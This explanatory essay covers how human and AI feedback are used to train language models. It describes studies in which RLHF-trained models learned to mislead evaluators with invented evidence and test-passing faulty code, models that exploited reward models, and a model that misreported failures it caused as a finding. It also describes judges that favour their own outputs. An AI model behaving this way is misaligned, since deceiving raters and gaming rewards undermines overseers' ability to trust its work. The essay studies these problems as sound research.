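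A model that gets better at arguing for its mistakes might also mislead raters. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known answers. In one, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program.

The researchers trained the question-answering model against two reward models, one that had learned from human judgements of similar arguments and one that had learned from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. A pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. Human evaluators then judged whether the outputs were correct. They had three minutes for each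 question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Error rate before RLHF | After | Wrong outputs accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

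The evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs after training, but the share of correct outputs barely rose. With the task-specific reward model, people judging the answers did worse than chance. The evaluators used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they hadn't become careless.

After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. Before training, an argument might start out supporting one answer and end up supporting the other. The trained model's faulty programs were also harder to read and often passed every test that an evaluator wrote. One of them passed 26.8 percent of the full set of tests, while the earlier model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3 percent, but only the earlier attempt failed the evaluator's first test.

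*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) reports serious problems in the code behind these results. During training, the program cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the passages. The language model could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and the reward models could only judge whether an argument sounded convincing.

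Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the Chatbot Arena reward model. They supplied the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, which can read texts of that length, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas in the original set-up it stayed at about 50. With the newer model but the shortened passages, accuracy was barely better than guessing, so the missing text explains most of the difference. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two versions, though they found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short.

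The human error rates are still real, because the evaluators had the passages and the wrong answers fooled them. The rerun casts doubt on whether ordinary RLHF would produce such a persuasive model, because when the reward depended on the passage, the model could score well by being right. But the original set-up is an extreme version of a common problem. Reading 5,000 tokens at 250 words a minute takes about a quarter of an hour, so an evaluator with three minutes also judges partly by how the argument sounds.

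The most direct remedy is to check the facts separately. When Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether the output was correct, accuracy improved and the remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This requires a known answer or someone with the time to establish one. For the passages, three to five people with no time limit provided the correct answers, so the better signal also came from humans, but it was much more expensive.

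### When raters disagree

Even careful raters don't always prefer the same answer. The researchers who compared summaries for Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another only 73 percent of the time, and there is more than one way to get that figure. Suppose that one summary in each pair really is better and that each researcher independently picks it with probability p. Two researchers then agree with probability

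p² + (1 − p)²

which is 0.73 when p is about 0.84. In that case the disagreements are slips, and collecting more votes would remove most of them. But the figure would also be 73 percent if the researchers belonged to two equal camps that never slipped and wanted opposite things in 54 percent of pairs. More votes would then only measure the size of the camps, and a single reward would represent a compromise that neither had asked for.

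Training raters can reduce slips and misunderstandings. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reported that raters and researchers, choosing among four summaries, agreed 38 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. Raters in that project liked summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded by giving raters detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular comments on their work. Raters then agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with one another.

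Some disagreement remains because people want different things. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed short statements from 1,500 people in 75 countries about how an AI model should behave. Forty-nine percent asked for truthfulness, and fewer than a quarter asked for any other single value. Even those who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it, as some wanted sources, some expert opinion and some unpopular views. People directly contradicted one another about how human a model should seem and how strict its safeguards should be.

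Many people also distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do on request. A choice between two answers can't record such a condition, or the reason for the choice. The statements were brief and all in English, and two people who sorted them independently agreed only moderately. The statements are therefore better evidence that views differ than of how many people hold each view.

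One response is to model the raters as well as the answers. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, point out that standard training treats a 3-to-2 vote just like a 5-to-0 vote. Their method estimates the true preference in each pair from the votes, then estimates how often each rater matches it, and repeats both steps until the figures settle. It then weights each pair by how far the reliable raters agree:

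weight = ½ · (1 + tanh(s/λ)), where s = 1 − H

H is the entropy of the vote in bits, with reliable raters' votes counting more, and λ controls how sharply a pair's weight falls as agreement drops. If all raters are equally reliable and λ is 0.5, a pair has a weight of 0.98 after a 5-to-0 vote, 0.75 after a 4-to-1 vote and 0.53, a little over half the unanimous weight, after a 3-to-2 vote.

Huang and colleagues report that this improved on standard methods. But the calculation assumes a single true preference for each pair, which they describe as a statistical estimate, not an objectively correct answer. It therefore can't distinguish someone who consistently holds a minority view from someone who makes mistakes, and it gives both less weight. This makes the method well suited to handling occasional mistakes but badly suited to handling disagreement between groups.

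### Human feedback written by AI

All of this assumes that people make the judgements. OpenAI has hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies, partly to catch sycophancy. In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that companies supplying these contractors had fired some of them for using AI to do the work (Cox, 2026, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*).

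Cox spoke to three people on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand contractors. One said that people use AI "all the time" and that "tons" had been caught. Another admitted using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, which two of them had worked for, said that its contracts prohibit using AI this way and that it immediately removes anyone it catches. These accounts show that some workers use AI, but not how often they do so.

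A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, described choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. Random choices do limited damage. If honest raters choose the better answer 75 percent of the time and one rater in ten chooses at random, the group as a whole still chooses the better answer 72.5 percent of the time.

Ratings copied from a chatbot are harder to deal with, because the chatbot can make the same mistake for every contractor who consults it. Those contractors will agree with one another, so a company that checks quality by measuring agreement may think their ratings are good. A method like that of Huang and colleagues could even rank these contractors among the most reliable raters.

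Paying people for feedback no longer guarantees that the feedback is human. Some of it comes from AI, and it is worse than the AI feedback a developer could collect openly. A developer that uses its own AI judge at least knows which model it is using, can write the instructions and can test the results against human ratings. Ratings that workers copied from an AI could spoil that test as well. If they came from a model similar to the judge, the judge's ratings would appear to match people's when they only matched those of a similar model.

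Employers respond by having other contractors review the work. According to an internal document, these reviewers should not use AI detectors, because the detectors are unreliable. They should judge the overall pattern instead, looking for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI and suspicious speed. Nobody has published how many cases this catches. It should work better for written answers and comments than for comparisons, since choosing one of two answers leaves no wording to examine.

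### What more feedback can mend

Sharma and colleagues suggest combining the preferences of more people, but that improves accuracy only if the typical rater is right more often than wrong. The evaluators in the first row of the table from Wen and colleagues were right 57.1 percent of the time before RLHF and 41.5 percent after. If their errors were independent and every question equally hard, a majority of five would be right 63 percent of the time before RLHF but only 34 percent after, so adding raters after RLHF would have made the training signal worse.

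More feedback of the same kind can therefore correct slips and careless clicking, and fill gaps in what raters have seen, such as the questions with false premises that were rare in InstructGPT's training. Recruiting raters from more places can correct a bias peculiar to one group, but a developer using a single reward still has to decide whose wishes prevail when groups want incompatible things.

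It can't correct an error that most raters miss, a shared preference for answers that agree with them, or a verdict they all copied from the same chatbot. To catch missed errors, developers need raters with more time, better sources, specialist knowledge or checking tools, or a test of correctness that doesn't depend on how convincing the answer sounds. To counter sycophancy, they need raters whom the advice doesn't flatter.

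## Whether AI judges, rubrics and checkable rewards can replace raters

A developer who can't get enough careful ratings can have a language model compare the outputs, have a program check them against a known answer, or have experts write criteria once for a model to apply thousands of times. All three methods reduce the number of ratings people have to give, but each still depends on people in a different way.

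### Harmlessness labels from written principles

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic replaced human judgements about harm with a "constitution" of 16 short principles. They started with an assistant that human feedback had trained only to be helpful, so it tended to comply with harmful requests.

In the first stage, this assistant answered a prompt meant to provoke a harmful reply, such as a request for help hacking a neighbour's wifi. The researchers had it criticise its answer according to a randomly chosen principle and then rewrite it, four times in all. The first rewrite usually removed most of the harm. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models did about as well without them. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

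In the second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each prompt. A separate feedback model read both, with one of the principles and the question of which answer was better by that principle. The probabilities it gave to "A" and "B" became the label. If it gave A 70 percent, the loss on the pair was

−0.7 · log σ(r_A − r_B) − 0.3 · log σ(r_B − r_A)

The loss is lowest when A's score is 0.85 higher than B's. A label of 100 percent would push the two scores apart without limit, and all-or-nothing labels worked much worse. The researchers mixed 182,831 of these AI comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model on both, and continued as in RLHF.

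Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than equally helpful assistants trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. It was also almost never evasive. But AI feedback can be overoptimized too, and with too much training the assistant began adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its answers.

The comparison with human labels was not quite fair. Anthropic's older harmlessness data favored evasive answers, partly because of the instructions raters were given. For the new test, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The experiment therefore compared a feedback model using new instructions with raters who had followed older ones, and raters who worked from the 16 principles might have done just as well. But the researchers could change the model's instructions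 by rewriting a few sentences and running it again, whereas changing the raters' instructions means collecting the comparisons again.

People still did much of the work. They made the helpfulness comparisons and wrote 42,496 of the provocative prompts, the worked examples shown to the feedback model, and the principles, which the researchers admit they chose in a fairly ad hoc way. Crowdworkers also made more than 18,000 comparisons to evaluate the finished models.

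### AI labels against human labels

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google made a more direct comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained some models with human labels and others with labels from PaLM 2, a Google language model, then had people judge the results. The human labels came from Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit summaries and Anthropic's earlier comparisons.

| Human evaluators' verdict | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
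|---|---|---|
| Summary preferred to the supervised model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful reply preferred to the supervised model's | 64% | 63% |
| Reply judged harmless | 76% | 88% |

When evaluators compared models trained on AI labels with models trained on human labels, they chose the first kind 50 percent of the time for summaries and 52 percent for helpful replies. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost less than a tenth as much as a human one.

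The AI labels came from a much larger model than the one being trained, so the smaller model might simply have been acquiring the larger one's abilities. Lee and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with a judge the same size as the model being trained. Evaluators still preferred the resulting model's summaries to the supervised model's 68 percent of the time.

This is the best evidence that AI labels can replace human comparisons on the tasks the researchers chose. But the researchers judged the results by what ordinary evaluators preferred, so a summary with an error that neither the AI judge nor the evaluators noticed would have counted in favour of both kinds of training.

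### How well AI judges agree with people

The most cited figures on agreement come from MT-Bench, a set of conversations that people and GPT-4 both judged in 2023. According to the summary in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), two people agreed on 81 to 82 percent of comparisons, and GPT-4 agreed with people on 80 to 85 percent.

Human raters make mistakes, which limits how often any judge can agree with them, so agreement of 80 percent is better than it sounds. If one answer in each pair really is better and people make mistakes independently, 81 percent agreement between people implies that each person is right about 89 percent of the time. A perfect judge would then agree with a person only 89 percent of the time. On the same assumptions, GPT-4 was right 88 to 94 percent of the time, about as often as a typical rater or more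 often.

But the agreement rate does not show whether a judge's mistakes have a pattern, which a reward model would learn along with the correct verdicts. Researchers have found several such patterns:

- **Position.** Some judges favour whichever answer comes first. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65 percent of the time. Lee and colleagues asked their judge twice, with the order swapped, and averaged the results. The largest PaLM 2 model chose the same position both times in 18 percent of cases and the smallest in 56 percent.
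- **Length.** When the MT-Bench researchers padded answers with reworded copies of their own points, GPT-3.5 was fooled 91 percent of the time and GPT-4 about 9 percent.
- **Self-preference.** A judge may favour text that it wrote itself.

Developers can correct for position bias by swapping the order of the answers, and partly for length bias by comparing answers of similar length. Self-preference is harder to correct, or even to measure, because a strong model's own answer may really be better. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, define it as a model scoring its own output higher than another text when human annotators consider the two equally good. They also found that the better a model became at recognising its own text, the more it favoured that text.

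Yang and colleagues measured how much 20 models favor their own answers when judging, without using human annotators. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2,000 answers on a ten-point scale, and the researchers treated two answers to a question as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. They then counted how often each judge chose its own answer over an equally good one, and subtracted a baseline measured on comparisons that didn't involve its own answers. More capable models were often no less biased, and some were more so. When judges compared answers on one quality at a time, the bias fell by 31.5 percent on average.

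Those figures depend on a rather loose standard of equality. The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the margin that counted as equal. To test the standard, however, the researchers had three experts group 1,000 answers by quality. The answers were chosen to be hard to separate, and the experts' groupings matched the automatic labels of equal or unequal for 79.8 percent of pairs.

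Self-preference also varies with the task. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) found that judges favoured stories from their own model family only slightly. Scores for identical stories changed with the character a judge had acquired in training, which would affect a training signal even if the judge could not tell which model wrote each story.

A judge that favours its own answer over an equally good one adds error only to close calls. A judge that ranked its own answer above a better one written by a person would do more harm, because a model trained on its verdicts would learn to avoid what made the person's answer better. Using a different model as the judge avoids direct self-preference, but Yang and colleagues cite evidence that judges can also favour related models.

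### Why a few human labels do not remove the bias

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* that adding some human labels to a large set of AI labels generally doesn't correct the bias in the AI labels.

Suppose that people choose the longer of two answers 40 percent of the time, and an AI judge chooses it 60 percent of the time. A developer has 10,000 comparisons labelled by the judge and 500 labelled by people. In the combined set, 59 percent of labels favour the longer answer. With N labels from the judge and n from people, the remaining bias is

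(judge's bias) × N / (N + n)

In this example, 95 percent of the bias remains. With 100,000 AI labels instead of 10,000, 99.5 percent would remain, and the larger sample would make the wrong figure look more certain.

The human labels are more useful for measuring the judge's bias than for diluting it. The developer has the judge label the same 500 comparisons that people labeled. If the judge chooses the longer answer in 61 percent of them and people choose it in 41 percent, the judge's bias is about 20 points. Subtracting 20 points from the judge's 60 percent in the large set gives the correct figure of 40 percent.

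Xia and colleagues apply the same idea to the loss used in direct preference optimization. Their corrected loss is

L = (average loss on AI labels) − (1/n) Σ wᵢ · [ℓᵢ(AI label) − ℓᵢ(human label)]

The sum covers the comparisons that people labelled, and ℓᵢ is the loss on comparison i with the label in brackets. Where the judge and the person agree, the difference is zero, so only disagreements change the result. The weight wᵢ adjusts for human labels on another model's answers. If each answer in a pair is twice as likely under the model that wrote the AI-labelled answers as under the one that wrote the human-labelled answers, the pair gets a weight of four. Human labels are less useful when the answers are unlike the AI-labelled ones, because a few pairs can get most of the weight.

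The correction removes bias but adds some noise, so whether it helps depends on the judge. Suppose the judge disagrees with people on 10 percent of pairs, choosing the longer answer when people prefer the shorter one in 9 percent and the reverse in 1 percent. The corrected estimate from 500 human and 10,000 AI labels is then about as precise as one from 1,130 human labels alone. If the judge disagrees on 30 percent, split 25 to 5, the corrected estimate is only about as precise as one from 440 human labels, and the developer would have done slightly better to use the 500 human labels alone. Statisticians can avoid that loss by giving a poor judge's labels less weight.

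In tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, the corrected methods outperformed simple mixtures and nearly matched models trained on all the available clean labels. In some of those tests, a model supplied the "human" labels because no real ones existed.

Xia and colleagues assume that the human and AI comparisons use prompts from the same source. This matters because a bias measured on requests for recipes may be quite different on requests for legal advice. They also treat human labels as the truth, so the correction would reproduce any preference raters have for confident wording or for agreement with the user.

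### Sending some comparisons to people

A developer can also choose which comparisons people label. For *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), Miranda, Wang and colleagues collected both human and AI labels for about 10,000 comparisons and trained reward models on many mixtures of the two. They then trained another model to predict how well a mixture would work, based on the features of the comparisons, and used its predictions to decide which comparisons to send to people.

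The chosen mixtures of human and AI labels produced better reward models than either kind alone, by 7 to 13 percent on RewardBench, a test of reward models. Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderate complexity. A plausible reason is that an AI judge can handle the easy cases and people may do no better on the hardest. But the method needs a set of comparisons with both kinds of label before it can save any human labels.

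A simpler rule would be to send people the cases where the AI judge is unsure. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, used uncertainty in a related way, although they gave doubtful cases less weight instead of sending them to people. They trained a small model on 30 percent of the human labels in a dataset and had it label the rest. Each AI label then counted in proportion to

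C = 2 · (σ(s₁ − s₂) − 0.5)

where s₁ is the small model's score for the answer it prefers and s₂ its score for the other. A gap of 3 points gives a weight of 0.91, and a gap of 0.1 gives 0.05.

Training on these weighted labels worked better than training on the full set of human labels, even when the small model had only 125 million parameters and had learned from 20 percent of the labels. This is possible because a single human label includes any mistake the rater made, while a model that has learned from 34,000 labels can average out many such mistakes. The weights also remove much of the influence of nearly tied pairs.

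However, another reward model scored the results, and no human evaluators took part. If both models reward the same superficial features, part of the measured improvement is not real. Filtering by confidence also catches only random errors. A judge that consistently overrates long answers will be confident about the comparisons it gets wrong, so a developer who sends only doubtful cases to people would not discover the bias. Sending people a random sample as well would reveal it and provide the measurements that Xia and colleagues need for their correction.

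### Rewards from checkable answers

Developers do not need a judge when a program can check whether an answer is correct. Researchers call the result of such a check a verifiable reward. The best-known model trained this way is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek (Guo, Yang et al., 2025).

They first trained a version called R1-Zero directly from a base model, with no instruction tuning. A rule checked the final answer to a mathematics problem, or ran tests on a program, and a second rule checked that the reasoning was in the required format. For each question the model wrote 16 answers. The advantage of answer i, which determines how much training raises or lowers its probability, was

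Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of rewards)

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1 point each, the correct ones have an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. If the answers are all correct or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Developers therefore need a large supply of problems that the current model solves only some of the time, each with a reliable answer.

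On AIME 2024, a competition for strong secondary school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training, though no rater had judged any of its reasoning. Guo and colleagues avoided neural reward models at this stage because they expected the model to exploit them.

But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. A rule that checks only the final answer does not penalize these problems. To train the released model, the developers started with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning that human annotators had helped rewrite and check. They also added a reward for staying in one language. The reward slightly lowered accuracy, but they kept it because people prefer text they can read.

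The last stage added reward models for general requests. The developers trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers labelled by DeepSeek-V3, another of the company's models, which judged each pair four times with the order varied. They trained the safety model on 106,000 answers marked as safe or unsafe according to written guidelines. They used these preference rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer use led the model being trained to exploit the rewards' errors.

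| Test | Before the last stage | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The last stage also included more reasoning problems, so the reward models don't account for all of the change. Still, the stage that introduced preference rewards hardly affected mathematics but changed the chat score a great deal. AlpacaEval's AI judge may also give verdicts similar to those of the model that labelled the training pairs.

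A verifiable reward measures only what its check covers. Wen and colleagues used two easy tests as a reward, and these correctly recorded whether a program had passed but didn't cover everything the user wanted. Someone has to write tests for the rest and notice when those tests still miss something.

### Checking facts automatically

A long answer has no single result to check, but a system can split it into claims and check each one. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, had a model write several biographies of the same person. A second model split each biography into claims, and a third checked every claim against Wikipedia. In each pair of biographies, the one with the higher share of supported claims counted as better. The baseline was the chat version of Llama 2, which Meta had trained with human feedback. Compared with it, direct preference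 optimization on pairs ranked this way, without human comparisons, cut the rate of factual errors by 58 percent in biographies and 40 percent on medical questions.

The method greatly reduces the fault it targets. Human raters are weak at this kind of checking because a crowdworker can't look up thirty claims in three minutes, as a program can.

A model rewarded for the share of its claims that are supported may learn to claim less, because an answer with one safe fact scores 1.0 while an answer with 18 correct facts out of 20 scores 0.9. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that rewarding accuracy alone can lead to short or irrelevant answers. They therefore rewarded accuracy, the amount of detail and relevance together, using an AI judge to assess relevance. Across six tests, the rate of hallucination fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points,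 and answers became 23 percent more detailed without becoming less helpful overall.

Such a reward also counts a true claim as unsupported if it is missing from Wikipedia, and a claim it counts as supported may still be misleading in context. These methods replace the rater as a fact-checker, but the developer still has to decide how much added detail justifies one more error. This is similar to deciding how much to penalize wrong answers in a short factual test.

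### Criteria written by experts

Rubrics make it possible to use expert judgement on tasks that no program can check. In *HealthBench*, Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe a test that OpenAI built with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. It contains 5,000 conversations about health and 48,562 criteria for judging the next reply. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and a model decides which of them a reply meets. The score for a reply is

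score = (points for all criteria met) / (total of the positive points)

Suppose someone reports chest pain spreading to the left arm. A rubric might give 10 points for urging an immediate emergency call, 6 for explaining what to do while waiting and 4 for plain language, and subtract 8 for suggesting a wait until morning. A plainly worded reply that urges the call but doesn't explain what to do meanwhile scores 14 of 20, or 0.70. One that explains what to do in plain language but suggests waiting until morning instead of calling scores 2 of 20, or 0.10. A preference comparison would record only that the first reply was better. The rubric also records why, and the developer can reuse it to score replies from future models.

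Arora and colleagues tested the grader, GPT-4.1, on criteria that several physicians had also judged. It agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. Checking whether a reply mentions an emergency call is much easier than judging which of two replies is better medicine, and physicians had already decided what a good reply should include.

Developers can also train models on rubric scores. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) partly automated the writing of rubrics by having language models produce one for each question, guided by expert reference answers. They then used the scores as rewards. The resulting model scored up to about 30 percent higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than one trained on an AI judge's single overall rating. HealthBench also uses rubrics, which probably helped.

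A high rubric score does not always mean good work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded models on tasks from the regular work of Epoch AI, a research group, against the criteria it would apply to an employee. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models in a later test met the employee standard either. In the earlier test, the best models may have met mainly the easier criteria. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 percent of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A rubric might give full marks for running the experiment and reporting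 a finding, unless it included a criterion for whether the finding was real.

### What developers report using

Developers' own documents describe a mixture of these methods, usually without saying how much of each they use. When Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to generate training data, including rankings of possible answers. This closely resembles the 2022 method, but with a much longer constitution. But Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, lists reinforcement learning from human feedback as well as AI feedback, and says that the company employs workers to choose between answers.

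DeepSeek has moved further from human comparisons. Its December 2025 report on DeepSeek-V3.2 describes rule-based rewards for reasoning and agent tasks. For general requests, a model grades each answer against a prompt-specific rubric. According to *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), OpenAI trains its reasoning models on written safety policies, using a judge model that has access to the policy. OpenAI still has hundreds of contractors rating real conversations.

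Spending on human data is rising quickly at one large supplier, which suggests that AI feedback is not simply replacing people. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reported in August that Mercor, which sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. In October 2025 the company put the figure at more than $1.5 million a day for about the same number of people. Average daily pay per contractor has risen from around $50 to more than $130, because they work more hours, earn higher rates, or both.

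Mercor's payroll can't establish an industry-wide trend, since the company may have taken work from its competitors. It also doesn't show that developers are buying more ratings. The Star describes white-collar professionals who teach models to do their jobs, which can mean writing problems, solutions and rubrics as well as judging answers. Demand for less specialised work looks weaker. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that Elon Musk's xAI had laid off about 500 general annotators while planning to make its team of specialists ten times larger. Developers seem to be paying more for each hour of human judgement and using it less directly, for example to write rubrics rather than rate each output.

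### Where the substitutes match human labels

There is little reason to pay people to compare answers in mathematics, or in programming with thorough tests, because an automatic check is more accurate than most raters and isn't affected by confident wording. Checking each claim separately has a similar advantage for facts that a reliable source covers.

In a direct test, AI labels matched crowdworkers' labels for ordinary summaries and helpful conversation. This justifies using AI labels for most comparisons, provided that the developer also has humans label a random sample to measure the judge's bias. AI labels have done at least as well on harmlessness, although the human labelers in those experiments were given flawed instructions. AI judges also do about as well on medical advice once physicians have written the criteria. A general-purpose judge without such criteria did worse as a source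 of rewards.

The evidence is much weaker for open-ended professional work. The models Epoch tested did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that involve judgement or learning a style from examples. When Claude Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch's house style, it put so much information into the chart that it failed to communicate, whereas Epoch's designer made a simple one. A rubric could forbid clutter, but only after somebody had seen the chart and objected. An AI judge that favoured its own model's charts would be unlikely to object.

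Some questions also depend on facts about people that an AI judge doesn't have. A student can say whether an explanation made sense, and a patient can say how much detail they want. The judge can only predict their answers from what other people have written or chosen. It may predict well for common requests, but a developer has to ask a new group of users to find out whether it predicts well for them.

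## Whether the need for human judgement grows with capability

Few people can judge whether a research plan is good. As models take on more work of that kind, human judgement could become more necessary, because there are fewer automatic checks, or less useful, because people can't check the work either. Much of the disagreement about this comes from confusing rating an output with deciding what outputs are for.

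### Why the need might last

A metric that works on weak models can stop working on strong ones. ROUGE's agreement with raters fell to chance on the best summaries that Stiennon and colleagues tested. Similarly, a benchmark stops distinguishing between models once they all pass it, and someone has to build a harder one. Measurement therefore still needs people, but this is a weaker reason to keep them rating outputs, since a new metric can replace the old one.

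Mistakes may also become harder to see and more harmful when missed. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider AI agents taking over the research meant to keep later AI systems safe. They argue that even if the agents didn't sabotage the work, they could produce convincing results with critical errors that neither people nor other agents notice, because much of this research has no clear test of success. Developers would then be confident that an unsafe model was safe.

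This makes good judgement more valuable without making people any better at it. If each rater independently picks the better of two answers 75 percent of the time, a majority of nine raters will be right about 95 percent of the time. If each rater is right only 60 percent of the time, the same reliability takes about 65 raters, and at 55 percent it takes about 270. The cases where a developer most wants human judgement may therefore also be the most expensive to rate.

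The third argument is that what people want is a fact about them, which a model doesn't learn by becoming skilled at a task. This holds even if people are bad at spotting errors. A model could prove every theorem in a textbook without knowing whether a reader wanted the shortest proof or the clearest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, says that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems and is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is a commentator's impression, not a measurement, but it shows that a model can be good at solving problems and still bad at understanding what people want.

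### What a new label adds

A capable model has been trained on a lot of text about what people like, though, and may be able to predict a rater's choice. If it correctly estimates that each of two answers has a 50 percent chance of being chosen, the rater's choice provides 1 bit of information. If it correctly gives one answer a 90 percent chance, the choice provides 0.47 bits on average, and at 99 percent it provides 0.08. A developer may therefore learn very little from another thousand labels for a familiar kind of request.

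Those figures assume that the model's probabilities are right, and even accurate probabilities can go out of date. Anthropic's early harmlessness comparisons favoured evasive answers, but by the end of 2022 its researchers were telling crowdworkers to prefer thoughtful ones. A model that predicted the older choices perfectly would have kept favouring evasive answers.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) tests whether models can anticipate what a group of people, in this case scientists, will come to favour. Six language models read research literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with what the same communities published in 2026. The models took up the right tasks and methods but rarely proposed the specific approaches that scientists went on to pursue. Experts who reviewed the work without knowing its origin gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas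 appeared in no human paper, which makes it less likely that the models had simply seen opportunities the scientists missed.

Asking several models instead of one may not help much. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) gave models 80 pairs of possible next steps for 19 machine-learning papers and had them choose one from each pair. When the models disagreed with the papers' authors, they sometimes shared a preference, such as for scaling up a method. These disagreements aren't necessarily errors, since the papers' authors may have chosen badly or been limited by their resources. But a developer couldn't treat agreement among models as independent confirmation of what researchers want.

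In new situations, people may not yet have a preference for a model to predict. Few people in 2020 had a settled view on how often an AI agent working alone for a day should stop to ask permission. A model can guess from how managers treat new employees, but users will partly find out what they want by working with the agent. Their first impressions may also change, as the GPT-4o update showed.

Sometimes people ask a question to get permission rather than information. Suppose a model predicts with 99.9 percent accuracy whether a patient will agree to an operation. The surgeon still has to ask, because only the patient's answer gives permission. Some choices in training are similar, such as how many needless refusals to accept for each harmful answer avoided, or whose wishes should prevail when groups want incompatible things. People can delegate these choices to a model, but delegating them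 is itself a decision people make.

Better prediction does not affect this part of the argument, which is much narrower than the usual case for human feedback. Decisions of this kind are too few to justify buying 100,000 comparisons, and contractors paid by the hour are probably not entitled to make them.

### Human judgement as a ceiling

If raters can't tell which of two answers is better, training on their choices can't favour the better one. If they pick the worse answer more often, training favours that answer. Persuasive errors like those Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied create this danger.

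The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton make a more general form of this argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). In RLHF, a rater usually judges an answer without seeing what happens when someone acts on it. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement and argue that it limits what a system can discover, because raters won't reward a strategy whose value they don't recognise. They want agents to learn over long periods from the consequences of their actions instead. Programs that learn from verifiable rewards already do this in a limited way, since a proof checker accepts a valid proof however strange it looks to a mathematician.

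Their own examples give people a larger role than the slogan suggests. An expert might judge a cake recipe by reading it, but Silver and Sutton would have somebody bake the cake and say whether it tasted good. That person is still judging a model's output, but does so later and with better evidence than the expert had.

They also suggest that a user could set a goal such as getting fitter. A neural network would turn the goal into a reward based on measurements like heart rate, sleep and steps, and adjust the reward when the user was dissatisfied. Experience can show that a programme adds 3,000 steps a day and cuts sleep by half an hour, but whether that is a good trade depends on what the user wants from being fit. Someone has to choose the goal, and if the measurements capture it badly, an agent will do more damage the better it optimizes them.

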